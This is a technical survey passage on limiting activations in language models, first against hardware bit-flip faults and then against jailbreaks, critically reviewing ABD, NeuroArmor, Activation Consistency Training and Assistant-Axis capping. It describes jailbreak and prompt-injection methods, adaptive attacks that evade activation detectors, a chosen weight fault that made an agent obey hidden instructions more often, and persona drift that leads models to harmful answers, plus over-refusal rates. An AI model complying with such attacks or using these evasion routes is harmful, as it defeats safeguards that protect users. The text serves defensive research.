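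The difference comes mainly from where the limits are placed. FT2 checks a linear layer only if its output reaches the next linear layer without first passing through a scaling step or an activation function. The layer that computes attention values meets this condition, but the query and key layers do not, because attention scales down the product of queries and keys, which also shrinks a faulty value.

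In the 16-bit format that these models use, flipping the top exponent bit of any value between 1 and 2 produces NaN ("not a number"), which spreads through every later calculation that uses it. FT2 replaces NaN values with zero. This usually does little harm, because the residual stream still carries the outputs of earlier layers.

Checks inside the attention calculation can add more overhead. *FT-Transformer* (2025) reports an average overhead of 14.3% for restricting values there in medium-sized models, but 62.5% for running the calculation twice and comparing the results.

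### Choosing a range for text

Recording ranges on 20% of a training set took Sun and colleagues 4.7 to 217.5 hours on one Nvidia A100 GPU, depending on the model and task. Developers may also lack suitable data, since a chatbot's users can ask about anything. Limits taken from other kinds of text can be too tight. When Sun and colleagues calibrated a model on tweets, code, translations or chatbot prompts and then tested it on factual questions, its share of correct answers fell by 1.09 to 1.81 percentage points even without faults.

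They compare this loss with the 0.92% to 3.03% of single-bit faults that spoil an answer in an unprotected model. This comparison understates the problem because bad limits can affect every answer, while a fault affects only the answers being produced when it occurs. If a fault struck one answer in 1,000, faults would spoil at most about 3 of every 100,000 answers, while the borrowed limits would spoil more than 1,000 of them.

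FT2 avoids separate calibration by setting new limits for every prompt. It records each checked layer's range while the model reads the prompt and produces the first token, doubles the limits, and applies them to the rest of the answer. The doubling is necessary because the first token gives too small a sample. In one test, the undoubled limits clipped so many ordinary values that the model gave more wrong answers than it did with no protection.

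This leaves the first token without limits, although FT2 still replaces NaN. Sun and colleagues consider the risk negligible because that stage took less than 9% of the running time, and in one model at most 0.41% of faults there led to a wrong answer. But *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026), which tested three models and 13 tasks, found that models were more vulnerable to faults while reading the prompt and producing the first token than later on. It suggested generating that token twice and comparing the results. The missing limits would matter most for long prompts with short answers, where producing the first token takes up more of the running time.

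Even a well-calibrated range can be too wide, because one pair of limits covers every token and every neuron in a layer. In Vicuna-7B, a chatbot based on Llama, Sun and colleagues found a layer in which most values were close to zero but a few legitimate ones were in the thousands. In the 16-bit format, flipping the top exponent bit multiplies a small value by 65,536, so 0.01 becomes about 655, which a limit in the thousands would not catch.

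### Clip or set to zero?

Because such large values are legitimate, Sun and colleagues clip them to the limit instead of setting them to zero. If the limit is too tight, clipping still preserves most of a large value, while zeroing destroys it. Chen and colleagues had seen the same problem in an image classifier, where zeroing made the model misclassify three of five test images.

Ma, Amarnath and colleagues found the opposite in *Error Resilient Transformers* (2026). The table shows their results with random flips in the outputs of linear layers, at rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. The scores are percentages correct, except for the translation model Marian, whose score measures similarity to a reference translation. The last two columns give the change in running time relative to the unprotected model under the same errors.

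| Model | No errors | Errors, no limits | Clipping | Zeroing | Time, clipping | Time, zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (text classifier) | 92.9 | 51.9 | 90.7 | 93.1 | −1.7% | −0.1% |
| Vision Transformer | 99.3 | 28.1 | 99.2 | 99.3 | +2.0% | +2.6% |
| GPT-2 | 62.4 | 0.2 | 52.0 | 62.1 | +0.4% | +4.6% |
| Marian | 52.7 | 6.3 | 51.9 | 52.5 | −43.5% | −42.4% |

Marian's large savings would not carry over to error-free use. They probably arose because the unprotected model produced long, garbled translations. In Llama 3.1-8B, at error rates of up to one in a million, zeroing recovered an average of 75.9% of the lost accuracy, while clipping recovered only 23.6%.

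The number of injected faults may explain why the two studies disagree. Sun and colleagues injected one fault per answer, so clipping left at most one value at its limit in the layer where the fault occurred. Ma and colleagues injected many faults, and clipping left many values at their limits.

Ma and colleagues also limit a linear layer's outputs only after a separate check indicates a fault. For each token, they compare the sum of the layer's outputs with a total computed from the layer's inputs and a stored sum of its weights. Without a fault, the two totals agree apart from rounding. If they differ by more than a set threshold, the system zeroes the values outside the allowed range. The mismatch is independent evidence of a fault, so an out-of-range value is less likely to be legitimate and zeroing it is safer.

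The best way to handle outliers can also vary within a network. In Lite-DETR, Syed and colleagues found that treating every layer the same way lowered the detection score on street scenes from 85.6 to about 67.6. The score recovered when they zeroed outliers after activation functions and clipped them in the attention blocks' linear layers.

### Range checks in memory

Ko and colleagues' RangeGuard moves the check into the GPU's memory. It divides all possible numbers into a few ranges, for example 0 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 8, and 8 or more. When the GPU stores a block of values, RangeGuard identifies each value's range and encodes the ranges in the 16 spare bits that accompany every 256 bits of data. When the GPU reads the block back, RangeGuard replaces any value that has changed range with a typical value from its original range.

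This solves the problem of wide limits, because the check uses each value's range before the fault rather than its layer's limits. If 0.01 becomes 655, RangeGuard detects the change even in a layer where 655 would be normal. It would not catch a calculation error, because the memory would receive the wrong result and encode that result's range.

Ko and colleagues ran 100 trials at each error rate, with realistic clusters of flipped bits in weights and activations. Without protection, Llama-3.1-8B lost accuracy at about one flipped bit in 10 billion, but with RangeGuard its accuracy stayed close to normal at one in 10 million. In a simulated GPU, the extra checking slowed a set of general computing tasks by 0.008%. Unlike the other systems, RangeGuard requires new hardware.

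### Flips chosen by an attacker

An attacker who can choose which bits to flip does not need to create a huge value. Reversing a weight's sign, for instance, changes the weight's contribution by only twice its original size. Several such changes could alter a model's behaviour while every activation stays within its range, much as adversarial noise got past the caps in image classifiers. The attacker might also raise a stored limit, which would disable the check for a whole layer.

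Chen, Syed, Sun, Ma, Ko and their colleagues all tested random flips. Syed and colleagues describe some of their faults as targeted, but they chose only the layer. We can therefore infer little from these studies' low error rates about protection against a deliberate attack.

A random fault in an AI agent gives some idea of what a deliberate one might do. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) flipped two random bits in a single weight in each of more than 4,300 runs. Many failures were obvious, such as an agent repeating one token until it reached its output limit. In others, the agent stayed fluent but took the wrong action, such as changing a transaction without good reason.

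On average, the faults hardly changed how often agents obeyed malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. But Rubey and colleagues picked one fault that had caused an agent to obey such an instruction and repeated it across a set of tasks. The attack success rate rose from 31% to 43% overall, and from 57% to 92% in tasks involving the messaging service Slack, while the agent completed its ordinary tasks as often as before. The researchers did not test range limits, so it is unclear whether a limit would have stopped this fault. An attacker who can search for such faults could also discard any that a range check would catch.

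## Activation Boundary Defense against jailbreaks

Activation Boundary Defense (ABD) stops jailbreaks by limiting the range of activations, much like the limits used against hardware faults. It is based on the theory that a successful jailbreak pushes activations out of the region where a model recognises a request as harmful. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Shaping the Safety Boundaries* after a large study of how jailbreaks move activations.

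### Where jailbreaks move activations

Gao and colleagues ran 32,507 prompts through Vicuna-7B, a chatbot with 32 layers. The prompts included 20,000 harmless instructions, 8,556 plainly harmful requests and 3,951 jailbreaks from seven attack methods. At each layer, they recorded the vector of the prompt's last token, which can draw on information from the whole prompt. They plotted these vectors in two dimensions, preserving the distances between them as closely as possible.

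The plainly harmful requests formed a cluster, whose edge the researchers call the "safety boundary". Most jailbreaks lay outside it. The two groups separated in the lowest layers, were furthest apart in the low and middle layers, and partly overlapped in the deep layers. To check this numerically, the researchers drew a ball around 80% of the harmful requests' vectors at each layer. Fewer than 40% of the jailbreaks fell inside.

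Earlier studies disagreed about whether jailbreaks act mainly in low, middle or deep layers. Gao and colleagues attribute the disagreement to small samples. When they plotted 100 prompts of each type, as one of those studies had done, a straight line separated harmful from harmless prompts, and most jailbreaks fell on the harmless side. With 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts, no straight line separated the two, and about half of the jailbreaks fell among the harmful prompts.

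They conclude that a closed boundary describes jailbreaks better than a straight one. The plots are weak evidence, because groups that overlap in two dimensions can be far apart in the original 4,096. The distance between jailbreaks and plain requests is also hard to interpret. Jailbreaks tend to be long or oddly worded, and one of the seven methods spells out words in ASCII art. Some of the shift may reflect this unusual form instead of a failure to recognise harm. Harmless prompts with the same odd forms would have helped to separate the two explanations, but the study used ordinary instructions.

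### The random-shift experiment

To test whether leaving the cluster causes compliance, Gao and colleagues took plainly harmful requests and pushed their activations in random directions. If a is the activation at some layer and û a random direction of length 1, the shifted activation is

a + r·û

where r is the distance. They measured the defence success rate, the share of harmful requests that do not yield a harmful answer, at increasing values of r. It started above 99% and fell as r grew, with a steep drop over a narrow range. In the first layer, the drop came between r = 10 and r = 20. They call the point of steepest decline the "most vulnerable distance" and treat it as an estimate of how far away the safety boundary lies. This distance increased with depth, which they take as evidence that low layers have the tightest boundaries.

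The increase may occur only because residual stream vectors get longer with depth, so a push of fixed size turns them less. Dividing r by the typical vector length at each layer would have shown whether the boundary widens relative to that length.

The measure of success is also flawed. Gao and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any of 18 phrases, such as "I cannot" or "Sorry". A large random push can make a model produce nonsense, which contains no refusal phrase and so counts as a harmful answer. Some of the decline may therefore come from damage to the model's language. Individual answers also varied erratically with the size of the push. When asked for a script to exploit software vulnerabilities, the model refused after a push of 5, complied at 30, refused again at 80, and began a slide presentation on the subject at 100.

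Jiang and colleagues found that random pushes do far less damage than carefully chosen pushes of the same size, so random pushes are a poor stand-in for jailbreaks.

### The squashing rule

ABD does not measure the safety boundary directly. It assumes that an activation has left the boundary when at least one coordinate is unusually large or small, and pulls such coordinates back. At each chosen layer, it replaces a coordinate x with

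x′ = α·tanh(β(x − μ)) + μ

Here μ is the average coordinate at that layer, which Gao and colleagues computed from 400 harmful requests, and α and β are positive settings. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so x′ always stays within α of μ. The rule is a soft form of clipping that levels off gradually instead of at a sharp corner.

The table shows what happens to a coordinate's deviation from the average, x − μ, under three pairs of settings.

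| Deviation before | α = 2, β = 0.5 | α = 2, β = 1 | α = 1, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.199 | 0.395 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 1.52 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

The first pair works as intended because it barely changes the small deviation and cuts the large one to 2. The second nearly doubles the small deviation, and the third halves it. This happens because tanh(z) is close to z when z is small, so a small deviation d becomes about αβd. The rule therefore leaves ordinary values nearly unchanged only if αβ is close to 1.

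Gao and colleagues say that α fixes the maximum deviation, which is correct, and that raising β widens the range of values the rule leaves unchanged, which is true only while αβ is below 1. With α = 1, for example, raising β from 0.5 to 1 restores small deviations to their full size, and raising it further enlarges them. If α falls as β rises, so that αβ stays at 1, the unchanged range shrinks. If a change of 5% is acceptable, that range covers deviations of up to about 0.4α, which is 0.8 for α = 2 and 0.4 for α = 1.

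The tuning procedure does not keep αβ near 1. It starts from the values in the table's last column, which halve every small deviation, and the paper does not report the final values. ABD may therefore rescale ordinary activations as well as limit outliers.

The shape of the rule is based on the observation that the coordinates at each layer roughly follow a bell curve. Gao and colleagues support this with a measure of how much the coordinates' distribution differs from a bell curve, which stayed below 0.1 at every layer. However, a handful of extreme values among thousands barely affects such a measure, and the rule changes those values most.

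### Choosing the layers

Squashing every layer could disrupt the model, so an automatic search decides where to apply the rule. For each layer, it chooses whether to use the rule at all, the values of α and β, and the fraction k of coordinates to change. It tries to maximise

J = w × (defence success rate) + (1 − w) × (share of layers left alone)

with w = 0.8. In a 32-layer model, adding a layer lowers the second term by 0.2/32, or about 0.006, so it pays off only if it raises the defence success rate by about 0.8 percentage points.

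Testing every combination would take too long, so Gao and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each trial based on the results of earlier ones. Their version sorts past settings into better and worse groups, estimates how common any new setting would be in each group, and tries the setting with the highest ratio of the better-group estimate to the worse-group estimate. Each trial began with a batch of 15 harmful requests, in which one extra refusal outweighed the addition of eight layers. The batch grew to as many as 50 requests if the defence success rate reached 90%.

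In J, the number of untouched layers is a proxy for the quality of answers to harmless prompts, which neither term measures directly. However, squashing one important layer could degrade those answers more than lightly squashing several others.

The search selected layers including 5 and 12 in Vicuna-7B, and 2 and 12 in Llama-2, a Meta chatbot with more safety training than Vicuna. Gao and colleagues think this confirms that low and middle layers are the most vulnerable. But the search started with the rule on only in layers 2 and 12, so the result partly reflects that starting point. In the larger Vicuna-13B, the search selected nine of 40 layers, including 26 and 29.

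The attack used for tuning was also weak. It was a version of GCG, which uses gradients to find a string of tokens that, when appended to a request, makes the model begin its answer by agreeing. The researchers used a single string for all 400 requests and gave the search only one step to improve it. When they later tested single-string GCG attacks on Vicuna-7B, the undefended model refused 87.5% of the requests.

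### Results on four models

The main tests applied four attacks to 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection of 520. Here GCG searched for a separate string for each request. AutoDAN evolves readable jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm, PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the prompt based on the target's answers, and DeepInception hides the request in nested fictional scenes. The table gives defence success rates in per cent, without and with ABD.

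| Attack | Llama-2 (7B) | Vicuna-13B | Vicuna-7B | Qwen (0.5B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 → 100 | 98 → 100 | 88 → 100 | 96 → 98 |
| GCG | 50 → 100 | 38 → 100 | 4 → 100 | 7 → 90 |
| AutoDAN | 98 → 100 | 14 → 74 | 6 → 44 | 14 → 36 |
| PAIR | 72 → 92 | – | 30 → 76 | – |
| DeepInception | 74 → 100 | – | 10 → 58 | – |

For Qwen against GCG, the paper's main text gives 98.74% and the appendix gives 89.74%. The appendix figure is probably right, since 105 out of 117 is 89.74% and most other results for this model and attack also fit a sample of 117 prompts.

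ABD works very well against GCG, the kind of attack used to tune it, and less well against attacks that rewrite the whole prompt. Fluent text may keep individual coordinates within their usual range while changing how the model interprets the request. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that ABD depends on the model's existing safety training, which is consistent with the difference between models. ABD cannot teach a model to refuse, so it can only help the model recognise a disguised request.

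The abstract reports an average defence success rate of over 98%. The paper does not explain this figure, and most of its results are lower. Llama-2 comes closest, averaging 98.0% over the four attacks, or 98.4% with unattacked requests included. Vicuna-7B averages 69.5% over the same attacks. In a larger test on the full AdvBench collection, with six attacks, Vicuna-7B averaged 86.5% including unattacked requests. That average includes a defence success rate of only 20.8% against AutoDAN, and three of the other attacks had failed on most requests even without ABD.

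The refusal phrases make all these figures less certain. One of the 18 phrases is "As an", so a harmful answer containing "As an example" would count as a refusal.

ABD was not the strongest defence tested on Vicuna-7B. SafeDecoding, which uses a specially trained copy of the model to adjust next-token probabilities, stopped 78% of AutoDAN attacks, 94% of PAIR attacks and 98% of DeepInception attacks, and took about as long to run as ABD. Intention Analysis, which has the model work out what the user wants before answering, stopped every attack on both Vicuna-7B and Llama-2, but it nearly doubled the running time and lowered the quality of ordinary answers.

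The advantage of ABD is that it barely affects the quality or speed of ordinary answers. GPT-4o-mini graded Vicuna-7B's answers to 1,000 ordinary instructions on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 3.279 without ABD, 3.332 with it, and 2.686 with Intention Analysis. ABD increased the average time per query from 2.291 to 2.302 seconds, or about 0.5%. Gao and colleagues did not test attacks spread over several turns of a conversation, or harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. ABD might make the model refuse more of these harmless requests, since it raised Vicuna-7B's refusals of undisguised harmful requests from 88% to 100%.

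### An attacker who knows about the limits

Gao and colleagues do not report any attack that searched for prompts while ABD was switched on. They accept that the defence may lead to new attacks, but their results cover only existing methods.

An adaptive attacker could look for prompts that change the model's answer while keeping every coordinate in its usual range. Some of the attacks on activations and embeddings described earlier needed only very small changes, which suggests this is possible. But those attacks changed vectors directly, and an attacker limited to text has fewer options.

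Running GCG against a defended model would be a useful test, but the result could be misleading. With α = 2 and β = 0.5, a coordinate that starts 10 away from the average passes on only about 1/5,500 of its gradient. GCG uses gradients to choose which tokens to change, so it might fail because of gradient masking even if effective prompts exist. A fair test would also include a gradient-free search or one that replaces the rule with a gentler function when computing gradients.

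The reported rise in the share of jailbreaks inside the ball, from less than 40% to 100% with ABD, does not show that being inside the ball triggers refusal either. A rule that pulls every coordinate towards an average tends to draw vectors together whatever their meaning, so harmless prompts may also end up in the ball. If they do, and the model still answers them normally, then being inside the ball cannot be what triggers a refusal. Gao and colleagues did not report where harmless prompts ended up.

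### Intervening only on suspicious prompts

ABD applies the same rule to every prompt. *NeuroArmor* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes a system that first checks whether a prompt's activations look suspicious by comparing the prompt with three safe variants on the same topic. For a request about making malware, the variants might ask for an analysis of the risks, an explanation of why a model should refuse, and a defensive review.

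The system runs the model on the prompt and its variants and records the last token's vector h at the final layer. It compares these vectors along a "safety direction" v, the average difference between the activations of safe and harmful prompts, scaled to length 1. The main comparison is the projection gap,

gap = | h(prompt)·v − average of h(variant)·v |

If the prompt scores −0.3 and its variants average 0.4, the gap is 0.7. In Llama-3-8B, 95% of the reference values were below 0.42, so this gap would be unusually large. The system also compares the angles between the vectors and v, and measures the spread of the prompt and its variants. A classifier trained on reference examples combines the three measures, and fixed rules add evidence from the text, such as signs of encoding or a build-up over several turns.

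If nothing looks unusual, the model answers normally. Otherwise the system pushes the activation towards refusal or, if the request seems harmless but badly phrased, towards a helpful answer. One version of this step replaces about 28% of the activation with the average of the safe variants' activations.

Lin and colleagues tested NeuroArmor on 2,416 jailbreaks. The share that got past Llama-3-8B fell from 41.56% to 1.57%, and the number of answers that GPT-4 judged harmful fell from 620 to 21. Unlike Gao and colleagues, they also tested 2,925 harmless prompts, many chosen because models often refuse them by mistake. The model refused 30.26% of these without NeuroArmor and 22.05% with it. Checking the prompts added about 20% to the running time.

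The defense needs its selective trigger, because applying the intervention to every prompt stopped all the jailbreaks but also blocked every harmless prompt. The variants matter too, since 30.32% of jailbreaks succeeded when the detector worked without them. The contribution of the activations, compared with that of the rules about wording, is less clear. The system had no stored variants for 82% of test prompts, so it built them from templates, which it chose by looking for words such as "malware" and "bomb". Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully separate the effects of the templates, thresholds and consistency checks.

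Attackers who knew about the detector did considerably better. An attack that searched for suffixes to keep the detector's measurements close to normal succeeded 15.6% of the time on Llama-3-8B and 21.8% on Gemma-2-9B. Paraphrases designed to evade the detector succeeded 8.4% of the time on Llama and 12.2% on Gemma. The strongest attack on Llama succeeded about ten times as often as ordinary jailbreaks did against the detector, but less often than ordinary jailbreaks did without any defence.

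Mitra (2026), in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, argues that this weakness affects a whole class of defences. Suppose a defence intervenes only when an activation at one layer is too unlike a benign reference, such as a typical direction or set of directions. In symbols, it acts when

similarity(h, reference) < τ

for some threshold τ. An attack that keeps the similarity above τ never triggers it. Checking again at every generated token does not help if those activations also pass. The conclusion follows almost directly from the definition, and the practical question is how easily an attacker can find a harmful prompt that meets the condition.

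Mitra proposed prefilling as an easy way to exploit the weakness. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the start of the model's answer, such as "Sure, here are the steps", and lets the model continue. Some services allow this so developers can control the format of answers. The paper originally reported that several defences that inspect only the prompt missed most such attacks or stopped few of them. In November 2026, Mitra added a note that errors in the evaluation code left the experimental results, including this one, unsupported. The theoretical argument stands, but the paper no longer provides evidence that prefilling exploits the weakness.

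### Training away the shift

Activation Consistency Training (ACT) tries to stop jailbreaks from shifting the relevant activations in the first place. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* tests it on five models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Each training example pairs a plain harmful request with a jailbreak version of it. The training adjusts the model to minimise

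sum over layers and shared tokens of ‖h(jailbreak) − h₀(plain request)‖²

where h₀ comes from the original model and h from the model in training. The two prompts may have no words in common, so the comparison uses only the tokens that follow the request and mark the start of the model's turn. There are usually about six. If the activations there match, the model should treat the jailbreak as it would the plain request, which it already refuses. A second term, computed on harmless prompts, keeps their activations close to the original ones.

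About 100 pairs and 100 harmless prompts were enough for each model. Unlike ABD, ACT imposes no limit when the model is in use, so a new kind of prompt could still cause a large shift. But the evidence that ACT resists adaptive attacks is much stronger than the evidence for ABD. The attackers, each trained against the model it faced, had 40 attempts at each harmful request. The table shows the percentage of requests on which at least one attempt succeeded. "Output training" uses the same pairs but trains the model to reproduce its original answer to the plain request. The last two columns give accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

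| Model | Undefended | Output training | ACT | MMLU before | MMLU after ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94 | 1 | 1 | 83.1 | 75.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100 | 30 | 0 | 80.3 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 36 | 14 | 60.9 | 57.4 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 88 | 57 | 33 | 69.6 | 66.9 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97 | 15 | 0 | 75.9 | 70.1 |

ACT lowered MMLU accuracy by 2.7 to 7.9 points, compared with 0.4 to 2.4 points for output training. The attackers could only submit prompts and see the answers. The researchers note that an attacker with access to gradients might still succeed.

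ACT was much less effective against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads for a user. In these training pairs, the plain version was the same task without the hidden instruction. Adaptive attackers still succeeded on 37% of the test cases with GPT-OSS-20B, on about half to two-thirds with Phi-4 and the two Qwen models, and on nearly all with Gemma.

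The researchers also tested prefilling by replacing each model's reasoning with text that concluded in favour of complying with a jailbreak. The ACT models still refused at least 98% of the time, while most of the models with output training usually complied. In a harder test on Qwen3-8B, the researchers also supplied the first sentence of a compliant answer, and the ACT model refused all 82 requests. They did not optimise these openings against ACT, so a deliberate search might find more effective ones.

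To find out what the training had changed, the researchers averaged the difference between the ACT model's activations and the original model's at the shared tokens, which gave one direction per layer. Adding a large multiple of this direction to the original Qwen3-8B made it refuse almost all jailbreaks, and subtracting the same amount from the ACT model made it comply with most of them. At half that strength, the original model still refused almost no harmless prompts, but at full strength it refused about 21%. The effect was similar in Qwen3-1.7B and only partial in the other three models.

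In the Qwen models at least, much of the difference between refusing and complying seems to lie along a single direction. This fits poorly with the closed boundary Gao and colleagues proposed and is a reason to consider bounding one direction instead of every coordinate.

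## Capping activations along one direction to hold a model's persona

Activation capping limits an activation along a single direction, whereas Activation Boundary Defense limits each coordinate separately. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) proposed activation capping as a way to keep chatbots in character. A language model first learns to imitate every kind of speaker in its training text. Developers then train it to play one character, a helpful AI assistant. The model can still play the others, and some of them will answer requests that the assistant would refuse.

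Lu and colleagues use the word "personas" for the characters a model can play. They found a direction in the residual stream, the Assistant Axis, that indicates how closely a model keeps to the Assistant persona. Capping prevents activations from falling too low on this axis.

### Computing the axis

The study covered three open models: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. With help from another AI model, Lu and colleagues drew up 275 roles, such as consultant, gamer, ghost and oracle, and five prompts for each role telling a model to play it. They also wrote 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, including one about people who take credit for others' work. Combining every prompt with every question gave 1,200 answers per role. Each model also answered the questions as itself, with neutral instructions or none.

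The researchers averaged the residual stream over the tokens of each answer. GPT-4.1-mini then picked out the answers in which the model fully took on its role, and averaging those gave one vector per role. At each layer, the axis is

v = (mean activation of the default answers) − (mean of the role vectors)

For example, suppose activations have only two coordinates, the default answers average (6, 2) and the role vectors average (2, 5). The difference is (4, −3), which becomes v = (0.8, −0.6) when scaled to length 1. The position of an activation h on this axis is its projection ⟨h, v⟩, the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and a higher projection means a more Assistant-like answer. The default average has a projection of 6 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.6 = 3.6, and the role average has a projection of −1.4.

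Any two sets of answers would give some direction, so Lu and colleagues checked whether the Assistant Axis reflects a real division among personas. They used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the role vectors varied most. In all three models, this direction ran from fantastical characters, such as ghosts and bards, to roles such as evaluator and consultant, and the default Assistant was close to the evaluator and consultant end. At the middle layer, the angle between this direction and the Assistant Axis was less than 45 degrees, whereas two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to 90 degrees apart.

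Pushing activations along the axis also changed how the models behaved. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen to act as a debugger and asked its name, it normally said it was Qwen. After a push away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. After a stronger push, it talked about praying to the god of the code.

The result does not depend much on the exact list of roles. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, recomputed Qwen's axis with only 30 roles and 50 questions. The new axis had a cosine similarity of 0.964 to the original, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Two separate runs of their own procedure produced axes about as similar to each other, at 0.969.

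### Persona drift

Lu and colleagues then looked for conversations that move a model away from the Assistant without any attempt at a jailbreak. Three other AI models played the users. Each had 100 conversations of up to 15 turns with the model under study on each of four subjects: coding, writing, the user's emotional problems, and the nature of AI.

Coding and writing mostly kept the models near the Assistant end of the axis. Therapy-like and philosophical conversations moved all three models well away from it, whichever AI played the user. Lu and colleagues call this persona drift. Gemma also drifted in some writing conversations, probably because the users asked for particular literary voices. Llama drifted most when discussing AI.

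Drift depended more on the user's latest message than on a slow build-up over the conversation. A regression on the text of that message alone explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next answer's position on the axis. Positions were high after requests for checklists, edits and technical explanations, and low after users confided something painful or pressed the model to describe its inner experience. Earlier turns still had an indirect effect because they shaped what the simulated users wrote next.

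The finding that coding keeps models in character may not hold for very long sessions. *ContextEcho* (2026) reports substantial drift in some models during coding work by AI agents, including one session of 9,643 steps, and extends the result to 23 models from 10 organisations. The drift appeared mainly in the models' tone and descriptions of themselves. Many of the models are closed, so this evidence comes from their answers rather than their activations.

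Lu and colleagues tested whether drift makes harmful answers more likely. They had a model play one of the 275 roles while answering a harmless question, then asked it something harmful, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack. They followed each of 2,750 openings with 440 harmful questions. The further the first answer was from the Assistant end, the more often the model gave a harmful second answer, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52.

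Squaring these correlations shows that position on the axis accounts for 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful answers. The choice of role explains much of the rest. "Angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Models near the Assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers. The experiment is weaker evidence about conversations that drift without role prompts, since role prompts caused the shifts here.

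### The capping rule

At each chosen layer, activation capping replaces the activation h with

h ← h − v·min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where v is the axis scaled to length 1 and τ is the cap. Suppose τ is 5. If the projection ⟨h, v⟩ is 3, the minimum of −2 and 0 is −2, so the rule adds 2v and raises the projection to 5. If the projection is 7, the minimum of 2 and 0 is 0, and the activation stays as it is. Despite its name, the cap is a lower limit here. Replacing min with max turns it into an upper limit.

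The rule can change every coordinate, but it moves the vector only along v. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the role average was (2, 5), with a projection of −1.4. A cap of 3 adds 4.4 × (0.8, −0.6), which gives (5.52, 2.36). The component at right angles to v stays at 5.2.

The vector v must be scaled to length 1. If v had length 2 and ⟨h, v⟩ were 3, a cap of 5 would raise ⟨h, v⟩ to 11 instead of 5.

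Lu and colleagues had already found that constantly steering a model towards the Assistant reduced harmful answers. Steering adds the same amount at every token, however Assistant-like the activation already is. Anthropic, where several of the researchers work, says in its summary of the study that constant steering risks damaging a model's abilities. Capping adds only enough to bring an activation to the limit.

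### Choosing the cap and the layers

For each model, Lu and colleagues calibrated the cap on 912,000 samples in which the model acted as itself or as another character. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the projections and chose the 25th, which gave the best trade-off between preventing harmful answers and preserving ability.

Lu and colleagues probably count percentiles down from the Assistant end, so a quarter of the samples lie above the 25th percentile instead of below it. They describe the 1st percentile as stricter than the 25th, which makes sense for a lower limit only if they count this way. They also place the average Assistant answer near the 25th percentile, and the Assistant should rank high on its own axis. If this reading is right, a cap at the 25th percentile would raise about three-quarters of the calibration samples.

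On either reading, the cap affects many ordinary answers because it lies close to the Assistant's average. If Assistant answers are spread evenly around that average, roughly half fall below it. Anthropic says capping acts only outside the normal range and leaves most behaviour untouched. The text a model writes may be mostly unchanged, since an activation just below the cap moves only slightly. But it is harder to see how a limit set at the Assistant's typical value acts only outside the normal range.

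Capping a single layer had little useful effect, possibly because later layers can push the activation back down the axis. Lu and colleagues therefore tried blocks of 4, 8 and 16 adjacent layers in Qwen and 8, 16 and 24 in Llama, at various depths. The best blocks were layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. They did not report capping results for Gemma.

### Results on jailbreaks

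The main test used 1,100 jailbreaks that tell a model to play someone likely to comply, such as an eco-extremist or a hacker, and then ask for something harmful. Without intervention, these jailbreaks succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on which of the three models was tested. The same harmful questions without a role produced harmful answers 0.5% to 4.5% of the time. Another language model judged the answers and agreed with a human on 91.6% of a sample of 200.

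Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama, though Anthropic's summary gives the reduction as roughly 50%. The jailbreaks succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time before capping, so even a 60% reduction would leave success rates of 26% to 35%, many times the rate for the same questions without a role.

Capping had little effect on scores in standard tests, and some settings slightly improved them. Lu and colleagues used 541 problems from IFEval (following precise instructions), 1,400 from MMLU Pro (general knowledge), 1,000 from GSM8k (school mathematics) and 171 from EQ-Bench (emotional intelligence).

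These figures are probably somewhat optimistic. Lu and colleagues chose the percentile and layers by comparing many settings on the same jailbreaks and benchmarks they reported results on, so some of the winning setting's advantage may be luck that would disappear on new prompts. They also ranked settings by the sum of the changes on the four benchmarks, so a gain on one could offset a loss on another. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), a general study of steering, recommends setting an explicit limit on lost ability, testing on held-out examples, and checking that the chosen direction does better than others.

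In their one comparison between directions, Lu and colleagues found that capping along the main direction of variation among the roles prevented fewer harmful answers in both models than capping along the Assistant Axis. The exact direction therefore seems to matter, even between two fairly similar ones. For this comparison they switched to faster software for running the models, and the switch alone lowered scores by 2% to 3%. A developer would need to measure how much capping lowers performance with the same software that will run the model for users.

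### Replayed conversations

Lu and colleagues also examined four conversations in detail. They ran each one normally and then replayed the user's messages with capping on.

In the first example, the user used a jailbreak to make Qwen play a broker of inside information. Qwen's position on the axis dropped, and it answered several unethical requests. The position rose again when the user asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research. With capping, Qwen still accepted the role but refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives.

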